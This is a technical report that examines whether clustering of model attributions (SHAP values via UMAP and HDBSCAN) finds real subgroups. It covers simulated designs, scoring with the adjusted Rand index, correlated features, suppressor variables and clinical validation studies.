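The three-class design could fill this gap with the following runs, which start from the published settings and use several random draws at each setting. The researcher should flip only training labels and score the clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The true groups for this score are Class 1, Class 2 and the two parts of Class 3, split by the sign of x₁.

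| Change | Settings | What an ideal model's attributions would do |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all coefficients | By 1, 2 and 4 | Shrink on the log-odds scale and keep the same groups |
| Flip labels evenly | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40% | Shrink on the probability scale and keep the same groups |
| Add training cases at each flip rate | 1,050, 4,200 and 16,800 | Stay the same |
| Add irrelevant features | 0, 10 and 100 | Give them zero |
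| Make flips depend on one irrelevant feature, x₁₁ | Half of the labels where x₁₁ is above 3, none elsewhere | Split every class by x₁₁ |

In the first four rows the ideal groups never change, so any drop in the score comes from the training or the clustering. If the score recovers with more training cases, estimation error caused the drop. In the last row, 10% of labels are flipped overall, as in one of the even settings, but an ideal model should produce more groups than there are pathways. A near-perfect score against the original groups would mean that the model or the clustering had missed a real pattern in the labels.

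## Whether the groups come from the data, the model or the clustering

Lin and Fukuyama's plots of attributions show four groups, two of them for Class 3. The exact log-odds attributions of the three-class formula have no gaps, so the gaps between groups in the plots must have another source. The noise schedule above is a test of when such groups disappear, which presupposes that they exist.

### Exact attributions form one continuous sheet

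With the weak terms at zero, x₁ has an attribution of 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ towards Class 1 and −4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ towards Class 2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 8x₁, and the same subtraction for x₂ leaves 8x₂. The raw values of both features can therefore be recovered from the attributions, so two cases have the same attributions only if their raw values match. The attributions also change smoothly with the features, and because the cases fill a square evenly, their attributions fill a curved sheet without gaps. The weak features only thicken the sheet, since each one's attribution is an evenly spread value multiplied by a coefficient.

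The cases do lie closer together in some parts of the sheet than in others. When x₁ rises slightly, the four attributions change at rates of 4 + 2x₂, 2x₂, −4 + 2x₂ and 2x₂, whose squares sum to 32 + 16x₂². For x₂ the squares sum to 32 + 16x₁². Multiplying the matching rates for the two features and adding them gives 16x₁x₂. A small patch of the square therefore grows in area by a factor of

√( (32 + 16x₁²)(32 + 16x₂²) − (16x₁x₂)² ) = 32 √( 1 + (x₁² + x₂²)/2 )

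This is 32 at the centre of the square, about 101 at (3, 3) and about 163 at a corner, so the cases are about three times as dense at the centre as at (3, 3) and five times as dense as at a corner. All three classes meet at the centre, so the groups should separate there. But HDBSCAN needs sparse regions between its clusters, and the centre is the densest region.

### How a confident model creates gaps

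Attributions of probabilities behave differently. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to the most likely class in every case, with the weak terms again set to zero. If only x₁ is known and it is above 5/6 (about 0.83), the average probability of Class 1 is between 0.55 and 0.58, depending on x₁. If x₁ is below −0.83, Class 1 is never the most likely class, whatever x₂ is. Both results also hold with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The next table, calculated for this report, gives the Shapley values for all cases in which both features are more than 0.83 from zero.

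| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | Class | x₁ towards Class 1 | x₂ towards Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, negative | 3 | 0.12 to 0.13 | −0.45 to −0.43 |
| Negative, positive | 3 | −0.45 to −0.43 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Both positive | 1 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Both negative | 2 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

These cases make up 25/36 (69%) of the data and fall into four tight clumps. A perfect attribution method applied to a perfect classifier would therefore show four groups if it explained probabilities, but a continuous sheet if it explained log-odds.

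A trained model's log-odds can bunch in the same way, because the labels don't show how large the true log-odds are. At log-odds of 10, about one label in 22,000 is unexpected, and at 60 practically none is, so 1,050 training cases are too few to distinguish the two. Once XGBoost predicts a case confidently, further trees change its score very little, so the model's scores probably level off far below the 60 that the formula gives at (3, 3).

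Groups that arise this way do match the pathways. But the empty space between them reflects how quickly the model becomes confident on either side of a boundary, and is not evidence of a natural break among the cases. Lin and Fukuyama explain log-odds for two classes but do not state which output they explained for three, so a reader cannot tell how much of the separation comes from the choice of scale.

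### Steps in tree models

The thresholds in a single decision tree can also create many gaps. Suppose a tree uses only x₁ and x₂ and compares each with four thresholds. The thresholds divide the square into 25 rectangles, and all the cases in a rectangle have the same attributions. The 450 test cases occupy at most 25 points in attribution space, with an average of at least 18 cases per point. Each point looks like a perfect cluster, but the number of clusters depends on how many thresholds the tree has.

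Lin and Fukuyama saw this in their 2026 experiment. The decision tree's attributions formed four major clusters, with many small clusters of a few cases each scattered around them. When they coloured the cases by leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, each cluster corresponded to a leaf. XGBoost and the neural network produced the four major clusters without the small ones. XGBoost adds up many trees, so its thresholds cut the square into much smaller rectangles, which partly smooths out the steps.

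An ordinary neural network's output varies continuously with the features rather than in steps, so its exact attributions form one connected set, as the formula's do. Cases can still bunch where the output levels off, but a chain of possible intermediate cases always links one bunch to the next. If a plot of the network's attributions shows an empty gap, the sample may contain few intermediate cases, the software may have estimated the attributions imprecisely, or the plotting method may have separated the bunches.

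It therefore matters which model's attributions Lin and Fukuyama clustered in 2026, and their account is inconsistent. They write in the text that they clustered the neural network's attributions because these formed the cleanest clusters, but they name XGBoost in the caption to the resulting plot. They applied this single clustering to the plots for all three models and concluded that the models seem to agree on the subgroups. Clustering each model's attributions separately and comparing the results would have been a stronger test.

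Lin and Fukuyama recommend XGBoost for finding subgroups partly because its tree structure encourages clustering. That structure is also a reason for caution, because the trees have thresholds whether or not the data contain pathways.

### The split on a weak feature

The finer clustering in the 2025 paper is a good test of how to interpret such groups. It split Class 1 by the weak feature x₉, which Lin and Fukuyama label Feature 8. One of the two new groups had large negative values of x₉, and the other had slightly positive values on average.

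Their favourable reading of the split has some merit. x₉ has a nonzero coefficient in the formula, so cases at opposite ends of its range have different class probabilities. A method that detected no difference between them would have missed part of the formula.

But a feature can have a real effect without dividing the cases into real subgroups. If a clustering method cut the evenly spread values of x₉ at −3, the 20% of cases below the cut would average −4 and the 80% above it would average 1. This split fits the description of the published groups well, so comparing averages cannot distinguish a discovered group from an arbitrary slice. The other seven weak features also have real coefficients, and a new draw of the coefficients could easily produce a split on one of them instead.

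The split is better read as a warning, because a physician who saw it in patient data might look for a biological difference between two types of patient when there is only a gradual effect. The mistake would barely lower an agreement score. If a clustering recovered the four true groups perfectly except that it split Class 1 into parts of 80% and 20%, its adjusted Rand index (ARI) would still be 0.92. Researchers should therefore report the number of groups along with the score.

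### What UMAP adds

UMAP can make groups out of data that have none. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 points from a single normal distribution of three correlated variables. UMAP separated them into distinct parts, and the plot changed whenever he drew new points and ran UMAP again.

He also tried UMAP on genetic data from Puerto Ricans, African Americans, and people in Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP placed each of the two American populations in its own cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA), which only rotates and flattens the data, instead spread them out between the European and West African groups with no clear separation. The PCA result fits what historians and geneticists know about their mixed ancestry, so UMAP had made a gradual difference look like a division into separate groups.

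Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, explain how this happens. They froze a finished t-SNE plot of two overlapping clusters, added one new point to the data and calculated where t-SNE would put it. As they moved the new point in a straight line from one cluster's centre to the other's, its position in the plot jumped between 47% and 48% of the way. Points in the overlap therefore land in one cluster or the other, and the plot shows two well-separated groups. Liu and colleagues found similar jumps in related methods.

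They also applied t-SNE to 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a smooth sheet rolled into a spiral, and the plot showed two disconnected pieces. The exact attributions of the three-class design also form a smooth curved sheet.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP plots of two data sets. One contained measurements of real cells, and the other was an "impostor" in which all points were almost equally far apart. The clusters were in different positions, but the plots otherwise looked much the same. A UMAP plot can therefore show clear clusters even when the distances in the data show almost no clustering.

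The strongest argument for keeping UMAP is that density-based clustering works poorly with many columns. The umap-learn documentation page *Using UMAP for Clustering* demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits. HDBSCAN applied to 50 columns put only 17% of the images into clusters and labelled the rest as noise. After UMAP reduced the images to two columns, HDBSCAN clustered 99% of them, and the ARI with the true digits was 0.92. But the page also warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can split clusters. It recommends raising the number of neighbours that UMAP considers for each point, because small values can turn patterns of noise into fine-grained clusters.

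This argument is weaker for the three-class design, because the exact attributions of x₁ and x₂ occupy only four columns and the weak features add comparatively little variation. Lin and Fukuyama describe their groups as a clustering of SHAP values, which could mean that they ran HDBSCAN on either the full vectors or the UMAP coordinates.

### How the settings of HDBSCAN affect the count

HDBSCAN itself affects the number of groups. According to scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* page, the default minimum cluster size is five cases, about 1% of the 450 test cases. More importantly, the method returns either at least two clusters or only noise unless the user allows a single cluster. An analyst who uses the default setting to test whether a class has one pathway or two therefore cannot get one as the answer.

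The hdbscan library's documentation shows how much the settings can change the clusters. On another set of handwritten digits, raising the minimum cluster size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left only two, with most of the images labelled as noise. This happened because a second setting, which controls how dense a region must be to count as a cluster, equals the minimum cluster size by default and so rose with it. Returning only that setting to 15 recovered most of the original clusters. Neither of Lin and Fukuyama's papers gives the settings for UMAP or HDBSCAN, although the code for the 2025 experiment is public.

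Other clustering methods have the same weakness. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) clustered explanations of models instead of cases. Bensmail split patient data into training and test sets in 100 different ways and, for each split, trained 100 logistic models that differed only in how strongly they penalised large coefficients. The explanations changed gradually with the penalty, but k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, still gave two groups in every split for LIME and between two and six for SHAP.

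Bensmail chose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own group than to the nearest other one. The average score for SHAP was 0.665 with three groups, 0.662 with four and 0.651 with five. Bensmail interprets these nearly equal scores as a sign that k-means was dividing one connected structure. The scores are fairly high, so a researcher who tried only three groups could easily have mistaken those groups for real ones.

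When Bensmail shuffled the labels, so that the models had nothing real to learn, the procedure still found two groups on average, so a count of two or more is not evidence of structure. The similarity between explanations did distinguish the real labels from the shuffled ones. On a scale where 1 means two explanations point in the same direction, every pair scored above 0.5 with real labels, compared with 51% and 67% of pairs in two tests with shuffled labels.

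### Scoring Class 3 by itself

Lin and Fukuyama's papers lack an agreement score, repeated simulations, and a design without a second pathway. The score is the easiest to add, but the obvious choice of score is misleading.

Take the 170 Class 3 cases in the 2026 test set and suppose that they divide evenly into two pathways of 85. A clustering puts eight cases from each pathway into the wrong group, so 91% are in the right place. Each found group then has 77 cases from one pathway and 8 from the other. The number of pairs that share both a pathway and a group is

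2 × (77 × 76)/2 + 2 × (8 × 7)/2 = 5,908

Each grouping by itself puts 2 × (85 × 84)/2 = 7,140 pairs together, out of 14,365 pairs in all. Chance would give 7,140² / 14,365 = 3,549 shared pairs, so

ARI = (5,908 − 3,549) / (7,140 − 3,549) = 0.66

The score looks low for 91% accuracy because random assignment to two equal groups would place half the cases correctly, and each error affects many pairs.

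The ARI over all 450 cases is much higher. The next table assumes that the clustering recovers Classes 1 and 2 perfectly.

| What the clustering does with Class 3 | ARI, all cases | ARI, Class 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the pathways perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misplaces eight cases from each pathway | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Leaves the class in one piece | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Cuts the class in half at random | 0.82 | −0.01 |

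A clustering that contains no information about the pathways still scores over 0.8, because the known labels inflate the score. Only the score within Class 3 measures whether the method found subgroups beyond those labels.

Cases that HDBSCAN labels as noise can also distort the score. In umap-learn's example without UMAP, the ARI was 0.05 when the noise counted as an extra cluster and 0.998 when it was excluded. Researchers should report both scores and the share of cases labelled as noise.

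### A test that can fail

A convincing test must include designs in which finding two pathways would be wrong. The protocol below combines four designs, two of which have no second pathway.

| Design | Correct result for an ideal method | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Published three-class design | Two groups within Class 3 | The model, attributions or clustering missed the pathways |
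| Published design with shuffled labels | No groups that recur across runs | The procedure creates groups from noise |
| Three classes, with Class 3 as one band | Class 3 stays in one piece | The procedure cuts a continuous class |
| Yes-or-no design with only a product term | The two pathways stay mixed | Small errors in the attributions have grown into groups |

Shuffled labels are a simple check, but a classifier trained on them will have poor accuracy, which would warn any careful researcher. The band design keeps the problem learnable. It replaces the product term 4x₁x₂ in both scores with the constant −8.3:

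f₁ = 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 8.3 + (weak terms)

f₂ = −4x₁ − 4x₂ − 8.3 + (weak terms)

With the weak terms at zero, Class 3 is the diagonal band where x₁ + x₂ is between −2.07 and 2.07. The constant keeps the class sizes at 31%, 31% and 37%, as in the published design. The cases (3, −3) and (−3, 3) are still in Class 3, but an unbroken row of other Class 3 cases connects them. The exact attributions within the band have no gap on either the log-odds or the probability scale. If the procedure splits Class 3, the cause must be the steps of a tree model, estimation error, UMAP or the clustering method. The ARI cannot measure this failure, because any split of a single true group scores zero. The researcher should instead count how often the procedure separates a substantial part of the class, say a tenth or more, from the rest.

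The product-only design uses log-odds of −4x₁x₂, for which exact Shapley values cannot separate the two pathways, but estimates from a finite sample can separate them slightly. In a sample of 1,050 cases, the average of x₁ typically differs from zero by about 0.09. If it is 0.09 and x₂ averages exactly zero, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are about 17.5 and 18.5 at (3, −3) and the reverse at (−3, 3). UMAP could exaggerate this small difference into two clear groups. These groups would match the true pathways, but they would result from chance variation in the sample and might not appear in another one.

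Each design also needs several runs with new data, coefficients and random starting values for the model and UMAP. The two published experiments both succeeded, but even if they used separate draws, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. With 20 successes in 20 runs, that lower limit would rise to 86%.

Craig and colleagues' repeated refitting is one way to combine runs on the same cases, but they kept the teacher model fixed and perturbed only the local models. A false group that comes from the teacher could therefore appear in all 100 refits. In a simulation, it is easy to retrain the whole model each time.

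Three comparisons in every run would show which step produces the groups:

- **Raw features.** The researcher applies the same clustering to all ten raw features and then to x₁ and x₂ alone. If x₁ and x₂ alone do as well as the attributions, the benefit came from choosing the right features. Schulz and colleagues compared attributions with raw features, but only with the full set.
- **No UMAP.** The researcher clusters the attribution vectors directly, with a single cluster allowed. Groups that appear only after UMAP need other evidence.
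- **Exact attributions.** The researcher puts the formula's own attributions through the same steps, on both the log-odds and the probability scale. If the log-odds version produces four separate groups, the embedding or the clustering has created the gaps.

Attributions should come from models that were not trained on the cases being explained, as in the 2025 experiment. Lin and Fukuyama do not say whether they clustered training cases, test cases or both in 2026. If a model has memorised a wrong label, its attributions for that case will explain the error, and several such cases could form a small group of their own. If held-out attributions come from a different model for each part of the data, differences between the models can separate cases that are otherwise alike. Averaging over many random partitions, as Lin and Fukuyama did in 2025, reduces this risk. With a single partition, the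 researcher can compare the clusters with the record of which model was used for each case.

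## Whether success in simulation carries over to real data

A method can pass every test so far and still fail on hospital records, because simulated data are much tidier. Real data seldom meet any of the conditions in Lin and Fukuyama's design, where the features are independent, no value is missing, the formula contains every cause of the label, and the two pathways to Class 3 lie in opposite corners.

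Missing values can carry information. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, 76% of patients had no nursing assessment, mainly because staff had judged them fit enough on admission not to need one. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, was 0.27 for a model without nursing data. Adding only whether an assessment existed raised this to 0.30, and adding the results raised it to about 0.36. Clustering the attributions could therefore separate patients partly by whether they had a nursing assessment.

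An unmeasured cause acts as label noise if it is unrelated to the features, but if it is related to one of them, the attribution method assigns the cause's effect to that feature. Subgroups may also lack sharp boundaries. If a disease worsens steadily, clustering may split one progression into stages that look like separate types.

### Two ways to remove a feature

The Shapley value can be defined in two ways, which treat correlation between features differently. Both use the model's average output when some features are unknown. The interventional, or marginal, definition fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen cases and ignores their correlation with the known ones. The observational, or conditional, definition uses only cases that match the known values.

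Under the second rule, a feature that the model never uses can receive credit. In an example worked out for this report, x₁ and x₂ have standard normal distributions and a correlation of 0.8, the model outputs x₁, and the case being explained has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

| Known features | Average output, ignoring correlation | Average output, respecting correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
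| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If the rule ignores correlation, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0. If it accounts for correlation, revealing x₂ first raises the output by 0.8, because x₁ tends to be high when x₂ is high. Revealing x₂ after x₁ changes nothing, so x₂ gets the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4, and x₁ gets the remaining 1.6.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect with US health survey data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received credit under the rule that accounts for correlation. They point out that this can be useful, for example to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers left out.

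The rule that ignores correlation can instead test the model on impossible people, such as someone with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. Even so, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the variant analysts found clearest to read treats every missing feature as independent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. In a test on loan applications, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking ignored correlation, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect on its prediction.

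The choice of rule also changes the distances between subgroups. Suppose two pathways differ by d in the attribution of one gene, and the data contain k identical copies of that gene, of which the model uses one. If the rule ignores correlation, the pathways are d apart. If it respects correlation, each copy gets an equal share of the credit, and the distance is

√( k × (d/k)² ) = d/√k

With ten copies, the pathways are less than a third as far apart. A pathway that affects many related genes would then be harder to find than one that affects a single gene, although biologists might have more confidence in the first.

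### Simulating the correlations

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark called XAI-Bench. Its simplest features are normally distributed, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. A formula then gives the distribution of any unknown features given the known ones. With two features, for example, an unknown x₂ has mean ρx₁ and variance 1 − ρ². Researchers can therefore average over the right distribution when they calculate Shapley values that respect correlation, whereas with real data they have to estimate it.

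When the features had a correlation of 0.5, SHAP's attributions for a neural network correlated at 0.81 with these reference values. SHAPR, a version designed for dependent features, reached 0.93, and LIME reached 0.71. SHAPR did better partly because it estimates the quantity that the benchmark treats as true, while SHAP usually estimates values that don't account for correlation between features.

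Liu, Khandagale and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the agreement between a feature's attribution and the change in output when that feature's value is replaced by one predicted from the other features. Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation between features rose, and LIME's score dropped by up to 90% at a correlation of 0.99. But even an exact attribution based on a feature's full value would score lower at high correlation. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, the part of one that the other cannot predict has a correlation of only √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14 with that feature's full value.

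One of the benchmark's labelling rules contains two subgroups. The features have weights 0, 1, 2 and so on when the sum of the features is positive, and the same weights in reverse order otherwise. This rule could be used to test whether clustering still works when features are correlated, but the published experiments score only the attributions.

### Features that help without predicting anything

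Correlation can also produce suppressors, features that improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the label by themselves. Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test, and the reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes, but it affects how a reading should be interpreted. For a reading of 140, the formula implies a 99.9% probability of diabetes after 35 grams of carbohydrate and 21% after 85 grams. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative attribution, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that it protects against diabetes.

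In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive exact attributions for a simpler problem. One feature is the signal plus a disturbance, and the other, the suppressor, is the disturbance alone, so subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. They prove that LIME, integrated gradients, and SHAP under both removal rules all assign importance to the suppressor.

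An adaptation of their problem can show how suppressors affect a clustering. The signal is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with equal numbers of each. Half of each group go to Scanner A, which measures the signal correctly, and half to Scanner B, which adds 2. The model subtracts the scanner's offset from the reading, so it always classifies patients correctly.

| Patient | Reading and offset, ignoring correlation | Reading and offset, respecting correlation |
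|---|---|---|
| Ill, Scanner A | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Ill, Scanner B | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Healthy, Scanner A | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Healthy, Scanner B | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

When the attributions don't account for correlation, the two groups of ill patients are 2.8 apart, while ill and healthy patients from the same scanner are only 2 apart. Someone clustering the attributions could easily mistake the difference between scanners for two forms of the illness. When the attributions do account for correlation, the two groups of ill patients are 0.7 apart and at least 1.4 from any healthy patient, so the false split is smaller but still present.

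Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the label, so they count credit to a suppressor as an error. The credit is correct by the standard of model truth, because the model uses the offset. For a scientist looking for subtypes, the definition matters less than the result, a group of patients who share only a scanner.

There are partial remedies. An older correction for linear models replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the scanner example, the covariance is 1 for the reading and 0 for the offset. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models. Its method reduced false credit on *XAI-TRIS* (2023), an image benchmark with known shapes on correlated backgrounds.

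Martin and Haufe instead calculate how the label would vary with breakfast if someone set the glucose value by hand rather than observing it. Setting the value breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets no credit. But this calculation needs a diagram of what causes what, which researchers looking for unknown subtypes rarely have.

A simpler check is to test whether each credited feature predicts the label by itself. This would correctly reject breakfast and the scanner, but it would also wrongly reject x₁ and x₂ in the yes-or-no product problem, where predicting the label requires both features and neither is predictive alone.

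### Where the models disagree

Lin and Fukuyama tried their procedure on two real data sets as well as the simulation. The first was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained models on 20,000 of its images and tested them on 5,000. A decision tree classified 80% of the test images correctly, XGBoost 96% and a convolutional network 98%. Yet XGBoost's attributions separated the digits better than the network's, which formed clusters for 5, 7, 8 and 9 and left the other six digits in one mass.

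Lin and Fukuyama explain that a convolutional network detects strokes wherever they occur, while SHAP assigns credit to individual pixels. Suppose a stroke covers pixel 1 in one image and pixel 2 in another, and adds 1 to the network's output in both. The attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 apart even though the network detected the same stroke. This explanation is plausible, but estimation error may also have contributed, because a network's SHAP values are hard to estimate from samples when there are 784 pixels.

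A more accurate model's attributions are not always easier to cluster, as this result shows. The result is less informative about hidden subgroups, because the digits were the labels the models had learned to predict.

The second data set, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, has 39 features for 2,422 people who were cognitively normal, had mild cognitive impairment or had Alzheimer's disease. XGBoost's attributions formed several subgroups within each diagnosis. The neural network's attributions showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's, with the cognitively normal people in a separate cluster. The models had agreed on the simulated data but disagreed on this data set, for which the true subgroups are unknown.

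However, the comparison is unfair. The network could not handle missing values, so Lin and Fukuyama used it only on the 737 people with complete records, who may differ from the rest. It trained on 515 of them, while XGBoost trained on 1,695 people. XGBoost can also split on whether a value is missing, so some of its subgroups may reflect which tests people had taken. Training XGBoost on the same 737 people would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

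The models' results partly agreed. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the network's plot by XGBoost's clusters, members of the same cluster stayed together, but there were no gaps between clusters. One would expect this if XGBoost's thresholds had divided a gradual progression into steps.

The average attributions of XGBoost's two Alzheimer's clusters also fit this reading. The table covers the two features that differ most between the clusters, an interview-based dementia rating and a short cognitive test. The last column, calculated for this report, is the attribution towards Alzheimer's minus the attribution towards mild impairment, summed over the two features.

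| Cluster | Rating, towards mild impairment and Alzheimer's | Test, towards mild impairment and Alzheimer's | Alzheimer's against mild impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19, 0.58 | −0.87, 0.84 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 0.59, 0.97 | −0.02, 0.31 | 0.71 |

Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two clusters might need different treatments, because the test matters more in Cluster 1 and the rating in Cluster 6. But judging by the last column, Cluster 6 may simply contain people closer to the boundary with mild impairment. The test and the rating also both measure cognition, so a tree model can divide the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. Real subtypes could still exist in either case, but researchers should rule out both explanations before proposing separate treatments.

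### How clinical studies check their clusters

When the true subgroups are unknown, clinical researchers check whether their clusters recur and whether outcomes differ between them. The inpatient-falls researchers applied k-means to the attributions of 3,016 patients who had fallen. To test the nine resulting clusters, they assigned 9,139 other patients, all flagged by the model, to the nearest cluster centre. The share who fell ranged from 12.5% to 45.0% across clusters, a spread of 32.5 percentage points. Five methods of clustering the raw features gave spreads of 7 to 11 points.

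Most of this advantage comes from two small clusters with fall rates of 45.0% and 24.8%, which together contain 253 patients, or 2.8% of the total. In the other seven, the rate ranges from 12.5% to 18.8%, a spread of 6.3 points. Removing extreme clusters would narrow the spreads of the raw-feature methods too, but for the remaining 97.2% of patients, the attributions did not clearly separate risks better than the raw features did.

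Different fall rates are also weak evidence of different reasons. Attributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, so clustering them partly sorts patients by predicted risk. Dividing the patients into nine bands of predicted risk would produce different fall rates without using attributions, and would be a better baseline.

Two clusters with nearly the same risk are more informative. In one, 13.8% of patients fell, and rehabilitation contributed most to the predictions. In the other, 13.6% fell, and complex treatments such as chemotherapy contributed most. The researchers used guidelines to suggest different preventive measures for each group, but have not tested whether the measures work.

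The researchers also repeated the clustering on 100 random resamples of the patients and got an average adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.86, so the groups were reproducible. But the groups were not well separated (silhouette score 0.155), so the researchers describe nine as a useful number of clusters rather than the only correct one.

Clusters can be highly reproducible even when the data contain only one group. For example, if k-means divides 3,016 values from a single normal distribution into two groups, it cuts them near the average. In a resample, the cut typically moves by about 0.03 standard deviations, so about 1% of cases change groups and the ARI is about 0.96.

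*Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes* tested its three clusters of women with migraine more broadly. The model predicted the volume of small white-matter lesions in the brain for 171 women. The researchers measured how much each cluster overlapped with its counterpart over 1,000 resamples, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of women in both clusters divided by the number in at least one.

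| Cluster | Women | Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Age-dominant | 16 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative risk | 59 | 0.77 |
| Migraine-dominant | 96 | 0.58 |

The largest cluster is the least stable. Two clusters of equal size with a coefficient of 0.58 share about 73% of their members, while two groups of 96 women chosen at random would have a coefficient of about 0.39.

Clustering the raw values of age and three measures of migraine gave groups quite different from the attribution clusters, with an ARI of 0.07. The attributions therefore did not simply reproduce the raw-value groups, but a random grouping would also score about 0. When the researchers clustered the attributions of only the 87 women aged 38 to 60, the ARI with the original clusters was 0.92, so the groups did not depend entirely on the youngest and oldest women. Both checks used attributions from the same model, which explained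 22% of the variation in lesion volume, or 10% when the researchers repeated the choice of features within each training set. They call the clusters "hypotheses rather than validated subgroups".

New cohorts provide a harder test. In *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry*, Bi, Åkerstedt and colleagues (2026) clustered attributions from 845 people in Greifswald, Germany, and described each cluster with simple rules. For a test of attention, they recovered two of four clusters in Liège and one in San Diego. For a memory test, they recovered three of six clusters in Stockholm. The cohorts differed in age, sex and how researchers had measured sleep and cognition, so a cluster that was not recovered is not necessarily false. Bi and colleagues describe the clusters as patterns in the model's decisions, not biological subtypes.

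Stability can show that a grouping is not an accident of one sample, and finding it again at another hospital can show that it is not peculiar to the first. But evidence that it is a real subtype has to come from something the model was not trained to predict, such as the insulin measurements in the study of African-born adults with diabetes. For falls, the best test would be whether patients with the same predicted risk but in different clusters respond differently to the same preventive measure.

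### Real features with simulated labels

Semi-synthetic data fall between simulated data and hospital records because the features are real, with their correlations and irregular distributions, and only the labels are simulated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of the genes at random, and defined a drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by their average attributions.

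The ranking that accounted for correlation recovered more of the 40 genes than the one that did not. A lasso model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the true cause. The dropped genes get credit only if the attributions account for correlation. This is the reverse of the loan result, and it supports the argument that the best rule depends on the purpose.

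That drug response is a plain sum, so every patient has the same coefficients and there are no subgroups to find. A test of clustering needs a formula with pathways, such as log-odds of −4x₁x₂ plus separate terms for x₁ and x₂, applied to two real features. The correlation between the features then affects how many cases follow each pathway. If both features are normal with average 0 and correlation r, they have opposite signs in a share arccos(r)/π of cases.

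| Correlation | Cases with opposite signs | Cases per pathway, out of 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 263 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 175 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 108 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 53 |

A method that succeeds with independent features may therefore fail with correlated ones simply because it has too few examples of each pathway.

The researcher can add other difficulties one at a time. Removing a feature after computing the labels creates an unmeasured cause, and keeping the gaps in the real records shows how missing values affect the clusters. But gaps that are related to a real illness will not be related in the same way to the simulated one unless the researcher builds that relation into the formula. Real features may also contain groups of their own, and a clustering that finds these has not recovered the simulated pathways. In the Alzheimer's data, for example, the cognitively normal people formed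 two groups in the raw features, according to how many copies they carried of a gene variant linked to the disease.

The main limitation is that the labelling formula is still invented, so success shows only that the method can find pathways of that kind in features like these. The test could still help explain the disagreement over Alzheimer's. If XGBoost and a neural network both recovered simulated pathways from the 737 complete records but disagreed about the real diagnoses in the same records, neither the small sample nor the correlations would be enough to explain the disagreement.
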